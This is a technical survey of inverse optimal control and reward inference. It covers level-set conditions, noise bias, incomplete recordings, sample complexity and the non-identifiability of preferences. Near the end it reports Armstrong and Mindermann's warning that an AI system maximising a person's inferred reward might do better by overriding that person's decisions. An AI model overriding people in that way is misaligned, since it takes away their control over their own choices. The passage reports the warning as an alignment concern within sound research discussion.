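V̂ is also a value function, though for a different cost. Dividing the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for V* by λ gives

0 = minᵤ [ (l + ½uᵀRu)/λ + ∇V̂ᵀ(f + gu) ]

Since λ is positive and doesn't depend on u, the same control achieves the minimum. V̂ is therefore the value function for the original cost divided by λ(x). This division leaves the ratio between the penalties on position and effort unchanged at every state.

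For the hand with V* = ½x² and π* = −x, suppose V̂ = ½x² + ¼x⁴ and λ = 1/(1 + x²). The slope of V̂ is x + x³, which λ scales to x, so the learned policy is u = −x. This equals π*, so the optimality gap is zero even though V̂ differs from V* at every position except the cup. The modified cost is (½x² + ½u²)(1 + x²), and its total along the optimal path from x₀ is ½x₀² + ¼x₀⁴, which equals V̂(x₀).

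The condition is easy to meet in one dimension. The gradient of any V̂ that increases away from the cup points in the right direction, and some λ corrects its size. Even the V̂ whose policy had a cost 11% above the optimum would give the optimal policy with λ = 1/m.

With two or more state variables, the condition is demanding. If V̂ has the same level sets as V*, its value depends only on the value of V*, as in the example, where V̂ = V* + (V*)². When each level set is in one piece, λ must then be the same at all states with the same future cost.

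If the gradients of V̂ and V* point in different directions, no λ makes the learned policy optimal. Suppose a hand in a plane follows ẋ = u and V* = ½(x₁² + 3x₂²), but the learner has V̂ = ½(x₁² + x₂²). The learned policy moves straight towards the cup for any λ, while the optimal policy first reduces x₂, which is penalized more heavily. Starting from (1, 1), even the best λ gives a cost 12% above the optimum.

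Engineers knew that level curves matter for optimality before anyone used them for inverse problems. Primbs and colleagues describe a variant of Sontag's formula that takes the control's direction from a control Lyapunov function and sets its magnitude to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. They report that this formula recovers the optimal controller when the function's level curves have the same shape as the value function's. They also extend the result to a controller that repeatedly plans a fixed time ahead and must end each plan on or inside a certain level curve of the function. If the shapes match, this controller is optimal however short the plan.

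### The missing scale

Primbs and colleagues could compute the size of the control because they were solving the forward problem and knew the cost. The formula that Tesfazgi and colleagues use for λ shows why this matters. Write a for ∇V̂ᵀf and b for ∇V̂ᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇V̂. Substituting λ∇V̂ for ∇V* in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives λa − ½λ²b + l = 0, and so

λ = (a + √(a² + 2bl)) / b

The learner doesn't know the state cost l, which appears under the square root, so the algorithm has to fit λ to the demonstrations. The theorem about level sets covers the case where the learner has the right λ, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm finds it.

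A wrong λ can raise the control cost substantially even when V̂ has the correct level sets. For the hand with V* = ½x², if V̂ = ½x² but λ = 3, the policy u = −3x has a cost 67% above the optimum. With λ = ⅓, the hand moves too slowly, and the cost is again 67% too high.

A fitted λ can also weaken the link to inverse optimality. For any λ, V̂ and û satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with effort priced at uᵀRu/(2λ) and a state cost of

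½λb − a

With λ from the formula, this state cost can't be negative. The algorithm's stability requirement is weaker, because λb only has to exceed a, whereas a positive state cost requires λb to exceed 2a. On the elastic band, with ẋ = x + u, R = 1 and V̂ = ½x², both a and b equal x². A fitted λ of 1.5 gives a stable policy, u = −1.5x, but the state cost is −¼x², so the demonstrator would have to like being away from the cup. If demonstrations show this policy exactly, the learner can reproduce it without error even though the usual assumption of a positive cost is false.

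A learner can at least check one consequence of the theorem. When there are as many independent controls as state variables, the policy determines the whole gradient of V*. In that case, if the fitted λ varies along a connected level set of V̂, λ∇V̂ isn't the gradient of any function, and the learned policy can't be optimal for any cost with the assumed R. This is a real possibility for the handwriting data, where Tesfazgi and colleagues let λ be a polynomial of degree 16 and didn't require it to be constant along connected level sets.

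Their paper also gives the demonstrator's cost as l + uᵀRu, but its formulas for the policy and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation are for l + ½uᵀRu. The theorem holds with the ½ restored. Without it, the correct policy is −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇V*, so computing V* from the stated cost and then using the stated policy would make the control twice as large as it should be. For ẋ = u with cost ½x² + u², this raises the total cost by 25%.

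### Tests with a known value function

Both methods have been tested with a known V*. In 2021, Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche used a linear system with two state variables, two controls and a quadratic cost, where Q had 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and R was 15I. They gave the learner 120 single steps of the noiseless optimal policy from part of a square ten units wide, and they checked the stability requirement on an 11-by-11 grid. The level curves of V̂ and V* agreed in shape where there were data, but elsewhere V̂ was not quadratic.

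The choice of R made agreement easier. Without discounting, the Riccati equation for this system gives a V* whose steepest curvature is 2.5 times its shallowest. For a V̂ that reproduced the optimal policy everywhere, the ratio would be 2.2, with the axes in the same directions. Its level curves would be ellipses 1.5 times as long as they are wide, compared with 1.6 for V*, a difference that is hard to see in a plot. Its values would be about seven times too low, but the shapes of the level curves don't show this.

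Tesfazgi and colleagues chose a nonlinear test in 2024. Finding V* for given nonlinear dynamics is usually hard, so they worked backwards. They picked the value function

V* = 0.1x₁² + 0.5x₂² + x₁x₂² + x₁⁴ + x₂⁴

and solved for a drift that made it optimal under a specified cost, with g equal to the identity matrix. The resulting system is unstable without control. The learner could use polynomials up to degree eight, twice the degree of V*, and saw single steps with a small amount of noise that vanished at the target.

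| Samples | Region covered | Agreement in the contour plots |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | Lower left quarter | Good in that quarter, poor elsewhere |
| 7 × 14 | Left half | Good in the left half, poor elsewhere |
| Full grid | Whole square | Good throughout, with small deviations |

The learned policy stabilised the system in all three cases, including where there were no data. In plots, the motion under this policy also resembled the optimal motion where the learner had samples.

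The poor agreement elsewhere is expected from the two-sample example. Suppose the samples in the lower left quarter are noiseless and lie in seven evenly spaced columns from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 0. Let W be the polynomial in x₁ whose slope is the product of the seven distances from these columns. W has degree eight, which the learner allows, and it is flat at every sample, so V* + W fits the data as perfectly as V* does with the same λ. The two functions are almost indistinguishable between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 0, but at the point (1, 0) the slope of V* + W is 18.5 instead of 4.2, so the learned policy would push more than four times as hard as it should. The algorithm's penalty on large coefficients makes such additions less likely but gives no evidence about which function is right.

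Neither paper measured the optimality gap in these tests or gave a numerical error for V̂ or the policy. Since V*, the cost and the dynamics were all known, simulating the learned policy from a few starting states would have been enough to compute the gap. Contour plots are a poor substitute, because a policy with perfect contours but the wrong λ can have a cost 67% above optimal, while in discrete time a policy can be optimal even when the contours are visibly wrong. The tests do show that both methods can recover roughly the right shape of the value function from clean, dense samples.

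### Where the gap is zero

The learner incurs no loss at a recorded state x when û(x) = π*(x). In discrete time, this removes the loss for one whole step. In continuous time, it barely reduces the optimality gap, because the gap is an integral over time and the learner passes through the state in an instant.

The total gap from a given start is zero only if the two policies agree all along the path from there to the target. The learner then follows the demonstrator's path, provided that the dynamics under the learned policy allow only one path from each state. Away from the path, û can take any value. For example, suppose a demonstrator moving in two dimensions reaches the cup along the x₁ axis, and a learner matches it on the axis but pushes outwards everywhere else. The learner's gap from a start on the axis is zero unless a disturbance moves it off the axis. With random disturbances, the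 policies must therefore agree in every state the disturbances can lead to.

For continuous policies, the gap is zero from every starting state exactly when û = π* at every state. With the usual policy formula, this condition is gᵀ∇V̂ = gᵀ∇V*, so the gradients of V̂ and V* may still differ in directions the controls can't push the state. If the formula includes a scaling factor λ, the condition becomes λgᵀ∇V̂ = gᵀ∇V*, which holds if the level sets of V̂ have the right shape and λ is correct. Noiseless samples can guarantee that the policies match if they fill the region ever more densely and the learner matches all of them with a continuous policy, or if V* belongs to a known class small enough for a finite number of samples to determine the policy.

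If V̂ only approximates V*, closeness in value doesn't guarantee a near-optimal policy. For the hand with V* = ½x², the function V̂ = ½x² + 0.01 sin(100x) is always within 0.01 of V*. But its slope is x + cos(100x), and a hand that starts from x = 2 stops at about 0.98, where this slope is zero. It never reaches the cup, so the gap is infinite. For problems with a deadline, *Optimal polynomial feedback laws for finite horizon control problems* (2023) bounds the extra cost, averaged over starting times and states, by a constant times the largest error in either V̂ or its gradient anywhere in the region and at any time before the deadline. The constant grows with the length of the period and shrinks as the penalty on effort increases.

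## What do noise and limited data do to the answer?

Even an optimal demonstrator can leave an imperfect record. Disturbances may alter its actions, sensors may measure the actions or the state inaccurately, and recordings may start late, stop early, or be too few. More data solves only some of these problems.

A small example shows which ones. A hand follows x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is its next position, and the demonstrator minimises the sum of qx² + 2u² over all steps, without discounting. The learner knows that the weight on effort is 2 and wants to find q, whose true value is 1. The optimal policy is u = −Kx. Writing the value function as Px², Bellman's equation gives K = P/(2 + P) and P² = q(2 + P), and eliminating P gives

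q = 2K²/(1 − K)

The demonstrator's gain is K = 0.5, which corresponds to q = 1.

### Errors in the recorded state

Suppose the hand's position x has variance 1, and a camera measures it as y = x + e, where the error e has variance 0.25 and is unrelated to x. The learner records the actions exactly and fits u = −Ky by least squares. The fitted gain is the average of −uy divided by the average of y². The first average is 0.5, the same as without the error, because positive and negative errors cancel out. The second is 1.25, because e² is never negative and adds 0.25 on average. The fitted gain is therefore 0.4, and the inferred state weight is 0.53.

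Some of the large position readings are camera errors that the demonstrator didn't respond to, so the demonstrator seems to care less about position than it does. More recordings would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

How much this matters depends on what the learner wants. The policy u = −0.4x has a true cost of 2.0625x², only 3.1% above the optimal 2x². But a learner who wants to know how strongly the demonstrator dislikes being away from the cup gets an estimate that is too low by almost half.

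Errors in the recorded action are less harmful here. They affect only the average of −uy, where they cancel out, so the fitted gain approaches 0.5 as the data grow.

### Disturbed actions

Now suppose the camera is perfect but the hand shakes, so the actual movement is −0.5x plus a random disturbance. Fitting each movement to its starting position still gives a gain of 0.5, because the demonstrator responds optimally to wherever the hand lands.

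A method that treats the whole trajectory as a single undisturbed plan can go badly wrong. Without disturbances, the optimality conditions for two successive steps combine into

qxₖ = 2(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)

A hand that starts at 8 moves by −4 and then by −2, which gives 4q = 4 and the correct q = 1. If a shake reduces the first movement to −3, the hand lands on 5, the demonstrator then moves it by −2.5, and the equation gives q = 0.2. If a shake in the other direction makes the first movement −5, the equation gives q = 2.33. The errors don't cancel even if both shakes are equally common. Least squares then converges to 0.76 instead of 1, because the shake affects both sides of the equation.

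### Treating the demonstrations as uncertain

Regressions in which the explanatory variables contain errors are known as errors-in-variables problems. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, show that minimising the KKT residual is one of them. They assume that several demonstrations are noisy copies of the same optimal sequence of actions, U*. The optimality conditions have the form

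J(U)β = 0

where β contains the cost weights and the multipliers for any limits. The matrix J depends on the actions, so noise in the actions distorts J itself. The least-squares estimate of β is then biased, however many demonstrations the learner has.

One remedy is to estimate the actions along with the weights β. The learner looks for a single action sequence U and weights β that satisfy the optimality conditions exactly, with U as close as possible to all the demonstrations. It alternates between this search and re-estimating the size of the noise from the remaining differences between U and the demonstrations. This version, total least squares, doesn't require the learner to know the noise distribution. If the learner knows the type of distribution, a Bayesian version finds the most probable U and β, using random sampling to estimate the noise covariance and choose a starting point.

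The table shows the root-mean-square error in the weights, averaged over ten runs. The noise is a percentage of the average optimal control.

| Simulated system and method | True weights | Ordinary residual, 5% noise | Ordinary residual, 20% noise | New method, 5% noise | New method, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper, Bayesian | 10, 5, 7 | 2.78 | 2.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Vehicle, Bayesian | 10, 10, 3, 3, 8, 5 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
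| Vehicle, total least squares | 10, 10, 3, 3, 8, 5 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Insulin dosing, total least squares | 1, 0.1, 10 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

On the vehicle, the ordinary method's error barely changes with the noise level or between runs, so it looks like bias rather than random error. For insulin dosing, the new method improves the weights only modestly but recovers the optimal doses much better than averaging the demonstrations does. At 20% noise, its dose error is 0.41, compared with 3.25 for averaging, because the optimality conditions rule out most of the dose sequences that noise could produce.

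Rickenbach and colleagues prove that their estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge to the truth as demonstrations accumulate, if the dynamics and constraints are linear, the features are quadratic, the noise has zero mean and the solver finds the global minimum. The theorem doesn't cover the vehicle and insulin models, which are nonlinear, and the solver needed careful tuning in each experiment. The weights must also be identifiable, because the proof shows that the true weights minimise the error in the limit, but any other weights that satisfy the optimality conditions at U* minimise it too.

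The method doesn't fit a demonstrator that corrects its own shaking, because each correction changes the plan, so the recordings are no longer copies of one sequence.

### Consistent estimates with random dynamics

Wang and colleagues allow for disturbances by making them part of the dynamics. For a candidate cost l and a function V, they define

ψ(x,a) = l(x,a) + γE[V(x′)] − V(x)

where E averages over the possible next states x′. If V is the value function for l, then ψ(x,a) is the extra cost of taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards. The demonstrator is optimal for l if ψ is never negative and is zero on average over the demonstrator's states and actions. This is a discrete-time counterpart of Pauwels and colleagues' convex test. Because ψ uses the average over next states, an unlucky disturbance doesn't count against the demonstrator.

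The learner chooses l and V to minimize the average of ψ over the recordings, while keeping ψ nonnegative everywhere and its integral over all states and actions at least 1. The integral constraint excludes useless costs, such as a constant. The cost is a weighted sum of known features, and polynomials approximate ψ and V, which makes the problem convex.

The recordings can be short even though the demonstrator plans for an infinite future. Since ψ is never negative, its average can be zero only if ψ is zero at essentially every recorded state. A few steps from many starting states can therefore replace long trajectories. Wang and colleagues assume that the starting states cover the whole state space, that the learner knows the transition probabilities, and that it records states and actions exactly. If the demonstrator's hand shakes, the learner has to record the intended action, not the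 actual movement.

Under these and some smoothness assumptions, the average violation ψ tends to zero with probability one as the polynomial degrees and then the number of recordings grow, so the demonstrator becomes nearly optimal for the learned cost. The learned weights converge to the true ones only if no other weights, apart from multiples of the true ones, explain the behaviour.

The learned policy can converge even when the weights don't. Wang and colleagues fit a neural network that minimises the estimated ψ plus the squared distance from the recorded actions, and they prove that it converges to the demonstrator's policy on the states the demonstrator visits. Behavioural cloning has the same guarantee, as they acknowledge, so inferring a cost is justified only if it improves performance outside the data. They tested this on a pendulum whose true dynamics differed by 5% from those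 the learner assumed. The training runs started at angles between −2 and 2. In a test that started at an angle of 3, a controller that planned with the learned cost did better than a cloned network. This is encouraging, but they tested only one starting point and report the result only as a plot.

In another pendulum test, the error in the weights fell until there were about 100 samples, then levelled off at roughly 5% with low-degree polynomials and 2% with higher-degree ones. The remaining error came from the polynomial approximation, so more data couldn't reduce it.

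### Correcting for the sensor

*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, by the same three researchers, addresses measurement error. When ψ is a polynomial, the learner needs only the average values of terms such as x², xu and x⁴, not the true trajectories. It can correct these averages if the distribution of the sensor's errors is known.

In the hand example, the average of y² is 1.25 and the error variance is 0.25, so the average of x² must be 1. Dividing 0.5 by 1 gives the correct gain. Higher powers work similarly. For a bell-shaped error with variance σ²,

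E[y⁴] = E[x⁴] + 6σ²E[x²] + 3σ⁴

Each correction involves only lower powers, which the learner has already corrected. The dynamics provide a second check, because the averages at one step can be used to predict those at the next. The method combines the corrected averages with these predictions by weighted least squares, then solves the same kind of convex problem as before. It also relaxes the smoothness assumption enough to include deterministic systems.

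The correction depends on how accurately the sensor is calibrated. If the learner assumes an error variance of 0.15 instead of the example's true 0.25, it infers q = 0.76. If it assumes 0.35, it infers q = 1.39. More recordings don't fix either mistake. The sensor's errors must also be independent of the true states and actions, which rules out a camera that is less accurate at the edge of its view.

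Correcting for the error can also make estimates from small samples less reliable. With ten independent recordings and normally distributed positions and errors, the corrected average of x² has a standard deviation of 0.56 around its true value of 1. It will occasionally be close to zero, which makes the estimated gain very large. The uncorrected estimate is biased but varies less between samples.

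In simulations of a linear system, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the states and actions and gave the learner 256 trajectories of ten steps. They scaled the three cost weights to a vector of length 1. Over 100 trials, the errors in the two state weights averaged less than 0.001, with standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115. On a nonlinear heating system, 512 trajectories of four steps reduced the mean error to about 0.02 at all three noise levels they tried. They didn't run an uncorrected estimator on the same data, so the results don't show how much of this accuracy came from the correction.

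They prove that the average violation tends to zero as the number of trajectories and then the polynomial degrees grow. They also conclude that the learned cost converges to the true one. This follows only if the true cost is the only one, up to scale, that explains the behaviour.

### Missing parts of a trajectory

A recording that stops early leaves out the future that the demonstrator was planning for. Suppose the hand moves by −4 from 8 to 4 and by −2 from 4 to 2, and then the camera fails. Write r for the weight on effort and λ for half the slope of the remaining cost at position 2, including the charge for being there. The optimality conditions for the two actions are

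4q − 4r + λ = 0

−2r + λ = 0

The solutions are q = 1, r = 2, λ = 4 and all multiples of these numbers. The learner therefore recovers the correct ratio of the two weights without knowing where the hand went next.

Dropping λ amounts to assuming that nothing after the recording matters to the demonstrator. With r = 2, the best fit is then q = 2, twice the true value. The fit leaves out the future benefit of being closer to the cup, so it needs a larger penalty on the present position to account for the demonstrator's effort.

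Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, generalise this calculation. With n state variables and k candidate features, the unknowns are the k feature weights ω and the n entries of the costate λ at the end of the recording. The costate summarises everything about the future that affects the recorded actions. The optimality conditions become

H [ω; λ] = 0

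where H is the recovery matrix, which the learner computes from the recorded states and actions, the dynamics and the features. In the example, H has the rows (4, −4, 1) and (0, −2, 1). Each further time step adds one row per control.

The rank of H, the number of independent equations it contains, shows what the learner can conclude:

- If the rank is k + n − 1, the feature weights are unique up to scale, and any irrelevant features get a weight of zero.
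- If the rank is lower, other solutions exist. The recording may be too short or too uninformative (a hand resting at the cup reveals very little), or several combinations of features may explain the same behaviour.
- If the rank is k + n, no combination of the features explains the recording, so the list is probably missing something.

Recording another step can't lower the rank if the dynamics at that step don't merge nearby states, so the learner can keep adding steps until the rank is high enough. With m controls, it needs at least (k + n − 1)/m steps, so adding speculative features raises the minimum length of the recording.

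Noise complicates the rank test because it usually makes all the equations independent, even with the right features. Jin and colleagues therefore compare the two smallest singular values of H, which measure how close it is to losing rank, and treat the weights as unique if the smallest is far below the next. This makes the test more tolerant of noise but doesn't remove the bias, because H still contains the measurement errors.

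One experiment compared the recovery-matrix method with ordinary KKT residuals on a linear system with a 100-step trajectory and no added noise. When the recording started at step 1, the ordinary method needed about 25 steps to find the right weights. When it started at step 3, the method needed 60, because the most informative movements came first. With later starts, the ordinary method settled on wrong weights until the recording reached the end of the trajectory. One of these weights was negative, for a state variable that the demonstrator penalised. The recovery-matrix method found the right weights after about 20 steps wherever the recording started.

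The recording still has to be continuous. A gap in the middle creates two recordings, and the first has its own unknown costate.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

In the hand example, the positions are now exact and the recorded actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. With N recordings, the typical error in the gain is 0.2/√N. The error in q is about six times as large, because q = 2K²/(1 − K) has a slope of 6 at K = 0.5. The optimality gap depends on the square of the error in the gain, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

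| Data | Error in the gain | Error in q | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recordings | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 recordings | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.001% |
| Unlimited recordings with the faulty camera | 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.1% |

A hundred recordings are plenty for learning a controller, but they still leave a 12% error in the estimate of the demonstrator's preference. Convergence in proportion to 1/N, which statisticians call a fast rate, depends here on the learner knowing that the policy is linear and on the cost rising smoothly around the best action.

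When there are finitely many states and the demonstrator always takes a single best action, one exact recording per state reveals the policy. Errors then come from states missing from the data. If each recording is drawn at random from 100 equally likely states, a given state has a 37% chance of being absent after 100 recordings and a 0.7% chance after 500. A rarely visited state takes far longer to appear, but its absence does little harm if the learner rarely visits it too.

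For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the learner has to estimate the probability of each action, and rare actions are the hardest to estimate. After 100 visits to a state with two actions, the estimated log-odds have a typical error of 0.25 if the less common action has a probability of 20%, but about 1 if it has a probability of 1%. This error affects van der Laan and colleagues' approach, which uses the logarithm of the policy as the reward. Performance comparisons are most reliable for policies that mostly take actions the demonstrator took often.

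**Horizon.** Small errors can build up over a long task. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. In a 100-step task, it will spend an average of 37 steps off course. Wang and colleagues give such compounding errors as one reason to infer a cost.

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching avoids this particular problem by comparing totals over whole trajectories. The number of recordings their bound requires is proportional to

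k log(2k/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

where k is the number of features, ε the permitted loss in total reward and δ the permitted chance of failure. The bound concerns performance, not the reward. Halving ε quadruples the number of recordings. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100 if ε stays the same, but the largest possible total also grows tenfold. If ε grows in proportion, the number doesn't change. The number of states doesn't appear at all, because the learner is assumed to know the dynamics and the relevant features.

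The consistency theorems for nonlinear systems guarantee convergence, but they include no comparable formula for how many recordings a given accuracy requires or how quickly the polynomial degrees should increase. The number of averages the learner has to estimate from noisy data gives some idea of the difficulty, and it grows quickly with dimension. Each polynomial coefficient multiplies one of these averages. A polynomial of degree six has 28 coefficients for the heating system, which has one state variable and one control, and about 296,000 for the seven-joint robot arm. Wang and colleagues leave higher-dimensional systems to future work.

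### When performance converges but the reward doesn't

The demonstrator in the hand example incurs a penalty of x² + 2u² at each step. Another demonstrator's penalty might depend on its position after the move instead of before it, making the penalty (x + u)² + 2u². The change is a form of potential shaping, so the optimal policy is u = −0.5x in both cases.

If the learner's features are x², u² and xu, it can represent both costs. Expanding the second gives x² + 3u² + 2xu, so the apparent weight on effort is 3 instead of 2. The learner could distinguish the two costs only if the recovery matrix had rank 3, but the rank never exceeds 2 if the recording stops before the end of the task.

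As the number of recordings grows, the estimated gain approaches 0.5 and the optimality gap approaches zero, but the estimated weight on effort may not converge. Both costs fit the true behaviour perfectly, so random variation in the data can determine which one fits the sample slightly better. Two learners with a million recordings each could infer almost identical controllers but quite different ideas of what the demonstrator wants.

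## What if the demonstrator is not optimal?

A shaking hand errs in both directions, so a learner that knows how much the hand shakes can correct for the errors. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who always underestimates how long a job will take starts late every time, and more recordings will only make this pattern clearer. The learner still has to determine whether the person likes starting late or plans badly.

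### One policy, opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a demonstrator as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the demonstrator's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state world always moves to B and stays there. At least three pairs explain this:

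- The demonstrator likes B and plans perfectly.
- The demonstrator hates B and always picks the worst plan available.
- The demonstrator wants nothing and moves to B out of habit.

Any reward can be part of an explanation, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Observing more tasks doesn't help, because a planner that maximizes R and one that minimizes −R do the same thing in every environment. Amin and Singh's carefully chosen environments can narrow down the reward of an optimal demonstrator, but they don't rule out either of these explanations in favor of the other.

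If a learner can't tell whether the reward is R or −R, no compromise policy can protect it against both possibilities. For any policy, the loss under R plus the loss under −R equals the difference between the highest and lowest possible total reward under R, so at least one of the losses must be half that difference or more.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

One response is to choose the simplest explanation of the demonstrator's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward.

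If planner p and reward R are the simplest pair that explains the policy π, a program can run p on R to get π, and a few more lines can define a planner that ignores its reward and does π, paired with a reward of zero. This habit explanation is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest one. The same is true of a greedy planner that maximises immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other. Turning (p, R) into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so every explanation has an opposite of about the same complexity.

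The result assumes that the learner knows the whole policy, that the policy is deterministic, and that the programming language can express these conversions briefly. The last assumption matters because program length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

These proofs show that simplicity doesn't rule out the wrong explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is considerably more complex than the habit explanation. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of each price was bias, and the policy doesn't contain that information. People also disagree, both between and within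 cultures, about which choices are rational.

Simplicity may still help to choose between explanations that are nearly tied. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of ten bits makes the shorter explanation about a thousand times more likely than the longer one. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the true explanation is the shorter one.

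Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of complexity. Counting running time doesn't exclude the habit explanation, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward doesn't exclude it either, because the habit explanation's reward is zero.

### Breaking the tie

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

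Fairly modest assumptions can exclude the worst explanations. If the demonstrator does better by its own reward than it would by choosing at random, it can't be the perfectly bad planner. If its actions depend on its reward, the habit explanation is also excluded. Neither assumption excludes the greedy planner rewarded for doing whatever it does, but requiring the reward to depend only on the state usually would.

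Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Another approach starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. In both cases, the researcher has to decide which planners to consider, and data can then help choose among them.

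Evidence about the demonstrator's internal decision procedure can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if he holds one particular pair. Bob is betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand from the odds, which favour her. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and be judging his hand from his confidence, which suggests she will lose. Her reward in the second case is the negative of her reward in the first, yet she calls in both. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether she was calculating odds or watching Bob, but we would still have to know which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

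Armstrong and Mindermann raise the problem because of value alignment, the task of making AI systems act according to human values. One proposal is to infer those values from behaviour, but they argue that better algorithms alone can't make this work. They also warn that if a system models a person as irrational and maximises their inferred reward, it would often do better by overriding the person's decisions than by respecting them.

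### Beliefs or preferences?

In both versions of the story, Alice plays rationally given what she believes about Bob's cards. A demonstrator's wrong beliefs can therefore look like unusual preferences, even when the demonstrator plans perfectly.

Suppose someone takes an umbrella on 80% of mornings. In a soft-optimal model with temperature 1, the log-odds of taking it are pL − 0.61, where p is the believed chance of rain, L is how much the person dislikes getting wet, and 0.61 is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. The 80% rate implies that pL is about 2, so the person could believe the chance of rain is 20% and have L = 10, or believe it is 50% and have L = 4. If a reliable forecast then puts the chance at 20%, the person would still take the umbrella 80% of the time in the first case, but only 55% of the time in the second.

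Economists usually resolve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Researchers can then estimate p from weather records and solve for L. As Rawat and Rust say, this is a strong assumption. If it rains on 20% of days but the person believes the chance is 50%, the inferred dislike of rain is two and a half times too large.

Without some such assumption, the demonstrator's choices contain far too little information to determine its rewards, beliefs and discount factor. A problem with ten states and three actions has 20 free choice probabilities but 301 unknowns, made up of 30 rewards, 270 free transition probabilities in the demonstrator's beliefs, and the discount factor.

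A researcher who knows the demonstrator's reward can instead infer the demonstrator's beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and co-authors (2025), which assumes that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Where players aim their serves then shows how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. The study also restricts the form of those beliefs, and it works because tennis has an obvious reward, which few everyday decisions have.

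Rawat and Rust also report that Abbring and Daljord (2020) could identify the discount factor under rational expectations with certain restrictions on rewards.

### Assuming the wrong model

Most methods fix the planner in advance. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far the demonstrator can differ from the assumed planner before the learned reward becomes unreliable, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker test requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger test requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

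They study three models of the demonstrator: one that always takes the best action, one that is soft-optimal, and one that is Boltzmann-rational. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions and Q* is the ordinary optimal value, with no bonus for entropy. It sometimes takes a worse action, but it values each action as if it would act optimally from then on.

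| Assumed model | Optimal policies are right if | Ranking of all policies is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | The model is exactly right and the demonstrator shows every optimal action | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann-rational | The demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | Only β is wrong |
| Soft-optimal | No simple condition | Only the temperature is wrong |

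The first model treats any action the demonstrator takes as optimal, so a single mistake is enough to make a bad action look as good as the best one.

The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. It doesn't matter how often the demonstrator errs or which errors it makes, as long as the best action is the most common one in every state. Systematic mistakes often violate this condition. If someone puts off a job on most days, even though by their own standards they should start it, the learner will infer that they prefer the delay.

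A learner can recover the optimal policy and still rank the other options wrongly. Suppose a driver takes the best road 80% of the time, a slightly slower road 10% of the time, and a road with a two-hour queue the other 10%. The Boltzmann model implies that the slower road and the queue are equally bad, so if the best road closes, the learner has no reason to choose the slower road over the queue.

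A learner who assumes the demonstrator is soft-optimal can get even the optimal policy wrong if the demonstrator is really Boltzmann-rational. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single option and another leads to a room with ten equally good options, each worth 0.5 more than the option in the first room. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses the second door 62% of the time. A soft-optimal demonstrator with temperature 1 would also get an entropy bonus of 2.3 (the logarithm of ten) for the ten options. Ignoring discounting, the learner subtracts this bonus from the 0.5 difference and concludes that the second room is worth 1.8 less than the first.

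None of the three models passes either test if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for almost any model in which behaviour stays the same under reward changes that preserve the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. They found the result for the discount factor surprising because researchers often choose it fairly arbitrarily.

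The theorem covers any error, however small, but it doesn't measure how bad the consequences are. In the two-state world, take the soft-optimal demonstrator that moves from A and stays in B 80% of the time. Its discount factor is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. If the learner sets v to zero in both states, the error does no harm. If it sets v(B) to −200 instead, the resulting reward fits the behaviour just as well. But at the correct discount factor, the v terms no longer cancel, which leaves the equivalent of an extra reward of −2 for every step that ends in B. The optimal policy is then to go to A and stay there.

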